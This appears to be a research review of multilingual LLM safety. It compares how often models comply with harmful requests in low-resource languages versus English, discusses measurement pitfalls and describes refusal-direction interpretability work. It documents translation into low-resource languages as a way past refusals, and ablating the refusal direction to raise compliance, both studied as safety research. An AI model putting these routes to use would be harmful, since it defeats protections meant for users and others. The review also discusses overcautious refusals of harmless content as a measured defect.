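Llama complied with about 11 of the 572 requests in English and about 474 in Yoruba. Gemma complied with more than half of the requests in Yoruba but fewer than 8% in each of the other 13 languages. With this many requests, sampling error is at most about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the Yoruba results. But Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in the table, so the problem could be specific to Yoruba.

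Ivanova's results suggest that it isn't. She applied the same method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added three languages. The classes come from Joshi and colleagues and run from 5 for the best-resourced languages to 0 for the least-resourced.

| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% |
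| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% |

Here compliance rises with every step down in resource class. Five languages and one model are too few to establish a general rule, and other factors may contribute. Belarusian, for example, is closely related to Russian and may benefit from what the model has learned in Russian. Tajik is just as close to Persian, but it uses Cyrillic while Persian uses Arabic script, so the model may have more trouble connecting the two.

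A larger model seems to help only a little. Going from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 14-billion-parameter version roughly halves the compliance rate in English, from 9.6% to 4.9%, but reduces it only from 74.0% to 61.5% in Yoruba.

Machine translation is a weakness of both studies because a mistranslated request may no longer be harmful, yet a model that answers it still counts as compliant. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked samples of safety prompts translated by a language model and found errors in 71% of those in Bengali and 36% of those in Malay. Ivanova reviewed her translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and says she is least confident about Bashkir.

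Translation errors probably inflate the rates for Bashkir and Tajik, but they seem unlikely to account for most of a gap of more than 80 points. The gap also appears, though much smaller, in MultiJail, which native speakers translated. Its results aren't directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues counted only harmful answers and tested different models.

*MPO* (2025) used a measure that doesn't require classifying answers. It tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues on 100 safety questions, each paired with a better and a worse answer. For each language, it computed a "reward gap", which reflects how strongly the model favours the better answer. The gap was significantly smaller in lower-resource languages than in the languages that dominate each model, and it tracked the harmful-response rate to some extent. The questions and answers were again machine translations, but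 the smaller gap can't be due to a classifier that misreads refusals in Thai or Korean.

### What resource level does not explain

Llama complied with 25.0% of requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean but only 10.0% in Thai, even though Thai has no more data than either. In all three models, Korean had the second-highest compliance rate, after Yoruba, and Japanese had the third-highest.

The models come from three different companies, so a quirk in one company's training data probably isn't the cause. The languages might matter, since Japanese and Korean differ a lot from English in grammar and word order. The result could also be a measurement error, if Google Translate softens requests in these languages or if WildGuard misses polite, indirect refusals after translation into English. Wang and colleagues' figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

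Models also did badly in Japanese in an earlier test. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that four widely used models gave unsafe answers more often in every other language tested than in English, and lists Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic among the least safe languages. The researchers say that these generally have the least text in the models' pretraining data, which does not necessarily make them low-resource. There is plenty of Japanese text on the web, but a developer may have used little of it.

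A large amount of training text in a language doesn't guarantee reliable refusals. *MPO* treats Chinese and English as the two dominant languages of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model complied with 14.9% of requests in Chinese, more than in Russian, Italian or Polish. Refusals presumably also depend on how much of the safety training was in each language and how well it carried over, and public measures of resource level don't capture either factor.

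### Harmful and irrelevant answers

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, separated failures to refuse from failures to understand. They sent GPT-4 machine-translated harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and sorted the answers into harmful, harmless (refusals) and irrelevant. They report two measures:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

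GPT-4 gave more harmful answers and more irrelevant ones in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. In the high-resource languages, its harmful rate was 0% to 2% and its following rate was 98% to 100%. In the low-resource languages, which included Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu, its harmful rate was 25% to 38% and its following rate was 65% to 82%.

The study's harmful rate leaves irrelevant answers out of the denominator, so it is higher than the harmful-response rate in other studies. Of all answers in the low-resource languages, about 22% were harmful, 26% were irrelevant and 52% were refusals. Harmful and irrelevant answers together give a compliance rate of about 48%, compared with roughly 1% in the high-resource languages. More than half of that gap comes from irrelevant answers.

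These rates are much higher than in MultiJail. For GPT-4 in Javanese, Shen and colleagues' figures imply a harmful-response rate of 27%, while Deng and colleagues' figures for Swahili and Javanese average 8.9%. The two teams used different requests, and only Deng and colleagues used human translators. Both teams found a gap, but its size evidently depends heavily on the test.

### When the gap appears in training

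Shen and colleagues also tried to find the source of the gap. They started with the base version of LLaMA-2 7B, which has had no safety training, and translated a dataset of human preferences about safe and helpful answers into several languages. They trained one model by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. They trained another by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. They compared both with Meta's chat version. The table gives each model's harmful rate, averaged over five high-resource and five low-resource languages.

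| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Multilingual RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The base model rarely refused in any language, so there was almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Every kind of safety training reduced the rate of harmful responses in both groups, but the reduction was larger in high-resource languages. Most of the gap in this model therefore comes from the uneven effect of safety training.

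The gap still appeared when Shen and colleagues translated their own safety data into every language, so it probably isn't due only to safety data being mostly in English. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help either, even in low-resource languages. Mostly English data may still explain the gap in Meta's chat model, since Meta did not disclose which languages it used.

The reward model chose the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. RLHF in Igbo or Kamba therefore rewarded answers more or less at random, which is probably one reason it achieved so little there.

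Shen and colleagues argue that this happens because the base model saw too little text in these languages during pretraining to learn from the safety examples. That seems likely, but their direct test provides weak evidence for it. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones. Both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the gap didn't shrink. Poor translation is another possible cause. The same system translated the training data and the test requests, and bad Kamba examples would teach a model little about refusing in Kamba, however much Kamba it had seen before.

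The chat version also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The next table combines the average harmful and following rates to estimate the share of all answers in each category.

| Version and languages | Refusals | Harmful answers | Irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, high-resource | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| Base, low-resource | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Chat, high-resource | 58% | 32% | 9% |
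| Chat, low-resource | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Meta's training raised the share of refusals by about 51 percentage points in high-resource languages and 11 in low-resource ones. In that sense, refusals are much weaker in low-resource languages. But the chat model gave a smaller share of harmful answers in those languages than in high-resource ones, because most of its answers there were irrelevant. GPT-4, a far more capable model, gave about the same share of harmful answers as the chat model in low-resource languages and almost none in high-resource ones. A failure to refuse in a low-resource language such as Igbo therefore becomes more dangerous as models get better at the language.

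### Broader benchmarks

*LinguaSafe* tests models on about 45,000 items in 12 languages. Some items are translations, some are English items adapted to the local culture, and some are harmful texts originally written in the language. Ning and colleagues summarise the results as a vulnerability score (lower is better). The score averages a model's results on multiple-choice questions about recognising harmful content with how often the model answers harmful requests unsafely, and gives more severe cases more weight. The table shows three of the nine models they tested.

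| Language | Resource level in *LinguaSafe* | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 15.6 | 14.0 | 34.7 |
| Czech | High | 16.2 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | High | 27.6 | 23.5 | 36.4 |
| Thai | Medium | 18.6 | 5.9 | 38.7 |
| Korean | Medium | 28.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
| Hungarian | Medium | 30.5 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| Malay | Low | 19.9 | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| Bengali | Low | 24.5 | 24.0 | 47.0 |

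Eight of the nine models scored worse in Bengali than in English, which supports the general claim, but only six scored worse in Malay, the other low-resource language. The differences within a resource level are often as large as those between levels. GPT-4o scored 11 points worse in Chinese than in Czech, and Llama scored 14 points worse in Bengali than in Malay.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better in Thai and Arabic than in English, but it also had high oversensitivity rates in both languages, meaning it often treated harmless content as harmful. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training had too few borderline examples in these languages.

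The vulnerability score and the harmful-response rate measure different things, and mixing them can be misleading. Llama's best vulnerability score among the 12 languages is in Korean, but Ning and colleagues also report a high rate of unsafe answers in Korean, which is consistent with the 29.2% compliance rate that Wang and colleagues measured. The model apparently recognised harmful Korean content fairly well in multiple-choice questions and still responded badly to harmful requests. Recognising harm and refusing to help with it are partly separate abilities, at least as these tests measure them.

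*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models in 12 Indic languages on prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics, and found that results agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. The models may be more consistent than this figure suggests. If agreement means all 12 verdicts match, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time, independently in each language, would give the same verdict in every language for only about 12% of prompts. The figure also doesn't show in which languages the models are less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes another study by the same pair, which covered 12 Indic languages and found that safety was consistently lower in those with fewer resources. In that study, requiring answers in a fixed data format led to more refusals without preventing harmful answers, so refusal counts can make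 a model look safer than it is.

### Which models and languages the evidence covers

The claim is best supported for instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in languages of class 1 or 2. The evidence for Yoruba comes from three companies' models, with compliance rates between 57% and 83%, while the evidence for Bashkir and Tajik comes only from Qwen2.5-14B. The 2023 version of GPT-4 also gave far more harmful answers in languages such as Hausa and Igbo than in high-resource languages. Gaps for better-resourced languages are usually smaller and vary between models. For example, Gemma's compliance rate is about four percentage points higher in Thai than in English.

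There is less evidence about newer proprietary models. *LinguaSafe* includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have since been superseded, and its least-resourced languages are Malay and Bengali. Results for these languages are weak evidence about Tajik. Developers could fill this gap with their own tests, but Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on AI safety and found that few developers report any work on multilingual safety. Without such reports, outsiders have little way of knowing whether newer models refuse more reliably in Yoruba or just answer more fluently.

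## The case that the gap is small, reversed or mismeasured

The largest safety gaps appear in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and commercial models don't always show the same pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers from five families of commercial models. English was the least safe of ten languages in more than a third of the versions they tested. They also examined several errors that could distort any comparison between languages, some by exaggerating the gap and others by hiding it.

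### English as the least safe language

The Stanford team sent each of the 315 MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, ten times to each of 61 configurations. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. GPT-5.2 graded each answer from 1 (a complete harmful answer) to 5 (a clear refusal), or 0 if it was irrelevant or incoherent. The researchers counted grades 1 to 3 as unsafe, which includes refusals that leak some useful detail. They excluded invalid and missing answers, which made up 0.7% of the total.

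The rates in the table are averages over all ten languages, from the safest configuration in each family to the least safe.

| Family | Base models | Configurations | Harmful-response rate | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
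| Total | 16 | 61 | | 22 |

The reversal is clearest in Grok, xAI's model family. Its harmful-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% in the versions that answer without reasoning first, and 10.0% and 6.8% in the reasoning versions. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found that the grades were right. The English answers complied in detail, while the answers in low-resource languages were short refusals.

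GPT models, by contrast, often had their highest rate in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would predict. English had the highest rate when the researchers pooled all 61 configurations, but that average depends heavily on Grok, which alone raises the English rate by about two percentage points relative to the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

### How many models show the reversal

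The 22 configurations are not independent findings, because the 61 configurations are 16 base models with up to four sampling settings each. Changing the settings had little effect on estimated safety. Two configurations of the same model differed by about a tenth as much as configurations of different models with similar harmful-response rates. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16, presumably the four Grok models, the DeepSeek model and one of the two Claude models.

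If all ten languages were equally safe, English would come last by chance in about one model in ten, or 1.6 of the 16. It came last in six, which is well above that, but four of the six are closely related Grok models (two versions, each with and without reasoning), so the evidence effectively comes from three companies. The evidence is also much weaker for DeepSeek than for Grok, whose gap between English and Bengali is equivalent to about 31 requests. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to about 3% of requests, or roughly nine of 315, so one or two requests could decide which language comes last.

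The researchers repeated the test with 3,080 requests from XSafety, the benchmark introduced in *All Languages Matter*. They had to leave out eight Gemini configurations and ran each request only once. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, now out of 53. However, eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal, and eight GPT configurations now did. Zhang and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that the reversal is not just a peculiarity of Grok on one benchmark. But half of the Grok configurations lost the reversal when the requests and some of the languages changed, so it seems to depend on the combination of model, requests and languages.

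The study doesn't contradict the large gaps found in open models, because it didn't cover Yoruba, Tajik or Bashkir. Most of its models are also the smaller or cheaper ones in their families, with names such as "mini", "nano", "flash" and "haiku".

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A harmful-response rate combines several things that the researchers wanted to separate. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from which pupils got which questions right. Here the pupils are model configurations, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as right. The probability that configuration $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $L$ is

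$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | The configuration's general ability to answer safely |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much better or worse this configuration is in language $L$ than in English |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the request is to answer safely in English |
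| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder language $L$ makes every request |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder language $L$ makes this particular request |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. As an invented example, suppose a configuration has an ability of 1.5, a request has a hardness of 0, and $\alpha$ is 1. The chance of a safe answer in English is then $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. Suppose another language has a general difficulty of 0.5, and this request is a further 0.7 harder in it. If the configuration has no special weakness in that language, the chance falls to $\sigma(1.5 - 1.2) = \sigma(0.3)$, or 57%.

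In a much safer configuration, with an ability of 4, the same extra difficulty of 1.2 lowers the chance of a safe answer only from 98% to 94%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 4. A small gap in a well-trained model may therefore mean only that the model is safer overall, not that its developer has done anything about other languages. Users are still better off with the smaller gap.

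Many combinations of values would fit the same answers equally well, so Zhang and colleagues had to add assumptions. They chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed about equally hard in every language and kept $\tau$ close to zero for them. For other requests, they assumed that $\tau$ was small unless there was strong evidence otherwise. In simulations where some requests were harder in other languages and others were easier, nearly all the anchors were good choices. When half the requests were harder and none were easier, 60% of the anchors were bad choices, which is worse than picking them at random. So the method is least reliable when a language makes many requests harder but leaves others unchanged.

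The formula also can't separate a weakness in Bengali shared by all the models from a general difficulty of Bengali. If $\delta$ fell by 0.5 for every configuration and $\gamma$ also fell by 0.5, every predicted probability would stay the same, so only the assumptions distinguish the two. The formula can still show that one model family does relatively better outside English than another, as Grok and DeepSeek do compared with GPT and Claude.

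Of the 275 non-anchor requests, 44% were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages, including Bengali, the third low-resource language. In each language, most requests were therefore no harder than in English. But the study that found the reversal also contains some evidence for the conventional view, because the two languages with the largest shares of harder requests are both low-resource.

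The researchers tested the formula by withholding some results and predicting them. When they withheld a random fifth, it ranked a safe result above an unsafe one in 94% of pairs, compared with 89% for the best simpler method. When they withheld a whole language, the figure was 87.5%, using only results from the other languages. Whether an answer is safe therefore depends largely on the model and the request, at least for these ten languages.

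Models that reliably refused one type of harmful request also tended to refuse other types, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusals come mainly from a shared mechanism. But the same pattern would arise if some companies did more safety training of every kind. Correlations between different models' test results are weak evidence about how any one model works internally.

### Confusion that looks like safety

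A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it, so a test may count confusion as safety. To see whether this explained Grok's results, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension. The corrected rates exclude the answers it flagged and the requests that the provider's system had blocked.

| Language | Harmful-response rate | Answers showing incomprehension | Corrected rate |
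|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension averaged 2.2% over the three low-resource languages, and correcting for it changed each rate by less than one percentage point. Misunderstandings would have to make up about 44% of Grok's Bengali answers to explain the whole gap between Bengali and English.

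However, the second model had instructions to count every refusal as a sign that Grok had understood, so a model that recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest of the sentence would pass the check. One could test for this with harmless requests that contain the same words, since a model that reacted only to the words would refuse those too.

Another way to check comprehension is to ask the model what a request means. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, using requests that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly restated both parts of a request 70% of the time. The researchers had found that refusal rates differed by about five percentage points depending on which part of the request was in the other language. When they counted only the requests that Gemini had understood, these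 differences changed by less than one point, so incomprehension doesn't seem to explain them.

The problem is bigger in less capable models, such as the LLaMA-2 chat model, whose answers in low-resource languages were mostly irrelevant. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, warn that models with up to 5 billion parameters often produce repetitive or garbled text, and that automated scoring may miss harmful content in it that a person would recognise. For such models, a low harmful-response rate in Igbo or Javanese is poor evidence of safety.

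### Errors in translation

Mistranslation can inflate the gap, as it probably did for Bashkir and Tajik, but it can also hide a real one. If translation turns a harmful request into nonsense, the model is unlikely to give a harmful answer and will look safer than it is.

MultiJail contains translation errors even though native speakers translated it. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a request about starting a car without its key had become a question about warming a car, and a question about selling illegal drugs had become one about selling medicine.

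Translation quality nonetheless explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, the part of the difficulty specific to one request in one language. $\tau$ averaged 0.58 for the badly translated requests and 0.13 for the well-translated ones. For the first configuration in the worked example, a difference of that size would lower the chance of a safe answer from 82% to about 74%. Bad translations therefore matter a good deal where they occur, but they are too rare to explain much of the overall variation. They are more common among the 50 largest values of $\tau$, where the researchers found six severe mistranslations and chance would produce about two.

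The 1% figure comes mainly from automatic measures of translation quality, which agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, especially in Chinese. Those ratings had an even weaker relationship with $\tau$, so better measurement might not change the conclusion. No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese translations.

The result also doesn't apply to machine-translated tests, such as those that produced the compliance rates for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Ning and colleagues found an error rate of 71% in machine-translated Bengali prompts, far above the 11% that the Stanford team found in the MultiJail translations it checked, though the two teams may have used different standards.

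Researchers who can't find native speakers often check translations by translating them back into English. Zhou and colleagues did this and compared the characters in the original text with those in the back-translation, but they caution that this doesn't measure whether the meaning is the same. For example, a system might translate "drugs" as a word that usually means medicine, then translate that word back as "drugs". The translation would look perfect even though the request had lost its harmful meaning. A correct translation can also score badly if the back-translation uses a synonym.

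Some studies also translate the answers into English before grading them, which may hide indirect refusals, as it possibly did in Japanese and Korean.

### Requests written for an English setting

An accurate translation may still not be an equivalent test. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 requests with perfect translations but very large values of $\tau$. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, including references to the FBI and American Social Security numbers. Five of the 12 also sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the other language. The researchers treat these mismatches only as a plausible contributing factor because the sample is small.

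They also report that large values of $\tau$ are more common for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. They link this to earlier research in which models represented physical concepts less consistently across languages. The evidence for theft depends heavily on the request about starting a car, which accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest values. Without those eight, the average for theft would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination (2.2). The average for weapons would still be higher, at 2.7.

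The English wording might help to explain the reversal. Requests written in English to expose weaknesses in models may lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared in XSafety, which used machine translation instead of human translation. But the XSafety requests were also originally in English, so that result can't rule out an advantage for English wording. Their better argument is that all the models received the same requests and only some families showed the reversal. Even this is not conclusive, because a model that refuses nearly everything would show little difference between languages however well the English wording worked.

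Some of the requests aren't clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless based on their wording, including one from a person who wants to stop criminals from using their credit card. The grading scale has no category for a helpful answer to a harmless question, so on these requests a helpful model may be graded unsafe and an overcautious one safe. If Grok is overcautious in Bengali, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in Thai and Arabic, part of its apparent safety there would be a defect. The Stanford team's main tests used datasets of harmful requests, so they can't separate real safety from overcaution.

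### Disagreement between judges

Studies of this size have to use language models as judges, which are fairly reliable at recognising refusals but less so at deciding whether an answer is harmful. In a pilot, Zhou and colleagues had two models grade the same answers from Gemini. The judges agreed about refusal 97.9% of the time, but one flagged harmful content in 6.4% of the answers and the other in 17.4%. This 11-percentage-point difference is larger than Grok's gap between English and Bengali.

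The second judge marked as harmful almost every answer the first had, plus 266 more. The two probably had different thresholds for how much practical detail makes an answer harmful. They agreed much more closely in the main experiment. The researchers then compared them with human verdicts on 185 answers. The judges matched the human verdict on refusal for 182 and 183 answers, and on harmful content for 178 and 177. Most of their mistakes on harmful content were harmless answers marked as harmful.

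A strict judge raises the harmful-response rate in every language, so differences between rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, replacing the judge changed none of the main differences by more than 1.1 points. But comparing differences helps only if the judge is equally strict in both languages, and they tested only English, Chinese and Spanish.

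Zhang and colleagues compared three judges in all ten languages. The judges disagreed about whether an answer was safe 16.0% of the time in Javanese, 9.5% in English and 7.3% in Italian. The Javanese rates are therefore less certain than the others. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-5.2 raised GPT-4o-mini's measured harmful-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, and that of the least safe Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7%. Two of the researchers graded 30 answers per language. Their grades matched GPT-5.2's very closely in English, Swahili, Arabic and Korean, and less closely in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese.

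These problems affect some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. The compliance rates for open models in Yoruba and Tajik depend only on recognising refusals, which judges do well, although back-translation errors could still affect them. Comparisons of harmful-response rates across studies are much less reliable, because each study uses its own judge and definition of harm.

### One answer or several

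Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts when only the random seed or the sampling settings changed. This randomness affects averages over hundreds of requests less than conclusions about single requests, such as which ones are harder in Thai, so the researchers collected ten answers to each request.

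They also found that answers were less consistent in low-resource languages, and an average rate can hide the effect of that inconsistency. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both English and Javanese, but in English it always fails on the same 10% of requests, while in Javanese it fails half the time on 20% of them. A test with one answer per request would find no gap. Over ten attempts at each request, though, the model would give at least one harmful answer to 10% of the requests in English and almost 20% in Javanese.

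### Newer tests and developers' own results

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that plain translation into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu now rarely elicits harmful answers from seven commercial models, with only DeepSeek exceeding 10% in any language. This supports the view that the gap has become small in deployed models, but the study used only 47 requests, too few to measure gaps of a few points reliably, and chose them because their machine translations scored well in back-translation. English also had the lowest rate for every model, including the DeepSeek and Grok models, the opposite of the Stanford result. However, the two studies tested different versions of Grok and mostly different languages.

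Developers could provide better evidence in their system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The first measure in the table is the share of harmful requests for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. The second is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that it refused. "Direct" means access without a system prompt, while claude.ai adds a system prompt with safety instructions.

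| Model | Harmless answers, direct | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Wrong refusals, direct | Wrong refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

Each figure combines all seven languages, so it only puts an upper limit on the gap between them. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of the harmful requests. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the failure rate in any one language could be at most 3.3%, even if every failure was in that language. Without a system prompt, the model failed on 5.33%, which would allow a rate of up to 37% in one language. The claude.ai result is therefore good evidence that any gap between these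 languages is small, but the result without a system prompt is compatible with a large one.

The low rates of wrong refusals also make it unlikely that Claude achieves its results by refusing anything that looks suspicious in Hindi or Korean. Harder requests might give a different result. Anthropic ran a more difficult test of wrong refusals on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, but only in English.

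These results don't show how the models behave in languages with much less data. Hindi and Korean have far more text available than Tajik or Bashkir, and Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A model that refuses reliably in all seven tested languages could still have a large gap in Yoruba, as Gemma-2-9B did.

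## The case that all languages share one refusal mechanism

A model that refuses less reliably in some languages may have a single refusal mechanism that requests in those languages fail to trigger. If so, the mechanism that produces refusals in English should also produce them in German or Thai, and strengthening it should restore refusals in a language such as Tajik. The evidence for the first prediction is strong among languages in which models already refuse reliably, but the second has been only partly confirmed.

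### English training and toxic text

Some of the early evidence came from work on toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six open models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. Before and after training, the models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt in a test set covering 17 languages. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained under 2% of those models' parameters.

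To explain this, Li and colleagues looked for the neurons behind mGPT's toxic text. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments and picked, from the model's 196,608 neurons, the 100 whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the classifier's direction. They then kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons raised the probability of words on the same subject in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them, so they are more or less the opposite of language-specific neurons. After the English training, their activity fell in every language. Lowering it directly, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

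The benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. It also correlated (r = 0.73) with how well the researchers could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal states. The training therefore seems to carry over more the more similarly the model already represents a language and English. If so, it should help little in a language such as Yoruba, but the researchers could not check this because their automatic toxicity scorer didn't support low-resource languages.

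Continuing a toxic sentence is also a different task from refusing a request, and the researchers noted that earlier work had found little transfer across languages for refusals. But a 2025 result also suggests a shared mechanism. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Poppi and colleagues found that damaging a model's safety training in one language weakened it in others, and that only about 20% of the parameters were involved.

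### The refusal direction

Most later work on refusals uses an idea from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Let $h(x)$ be the residual stream vector at a chosen layer, once the model has read the whole request $x$. The refusal direction is the average of this vector over a set $H$ of harmful requests minus its average over a set $B$ of harmless ones:

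$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Any request then gets a score, its projection onto the direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state on harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded from tests in English that this single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Adding it to the residual stream made models refuse harmless requests.

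"A single direction" is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. However, steering a model with any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers suggest that refusals share a common core, with additional features that shape the style of each kind.

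### Comparing directions between languages

If refusal works the same way in every language, a direction computed from German requests should match one computed from Thai requests. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(r_1, r_2) = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert\,\lVert r_2 \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. With thousands of dimensions, two random vectors nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so even a moderate similarity is unlikely to arise by chance. But the measure ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a similarity of 1, although the second is a tenth as long.

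Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from translated requests and found that they were approximately parallel across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12, close to where the researchers extracted the directions. Removing the direction computed in German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to roughly 90% or more in every safety-aligned language, in all three models. Strengthening the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

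This is good evidence that one mechanism governs refusals in English, German, Chinese and Thai, because it comes from changing the model, not just comparing averages. It is weaker evidence about the languages with the largest gaps. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, the model still complied with 28% of Yoruba requests, about half its normal rate. The direction computed in Yoruba also had little effect on most other languages, though it worked somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do.

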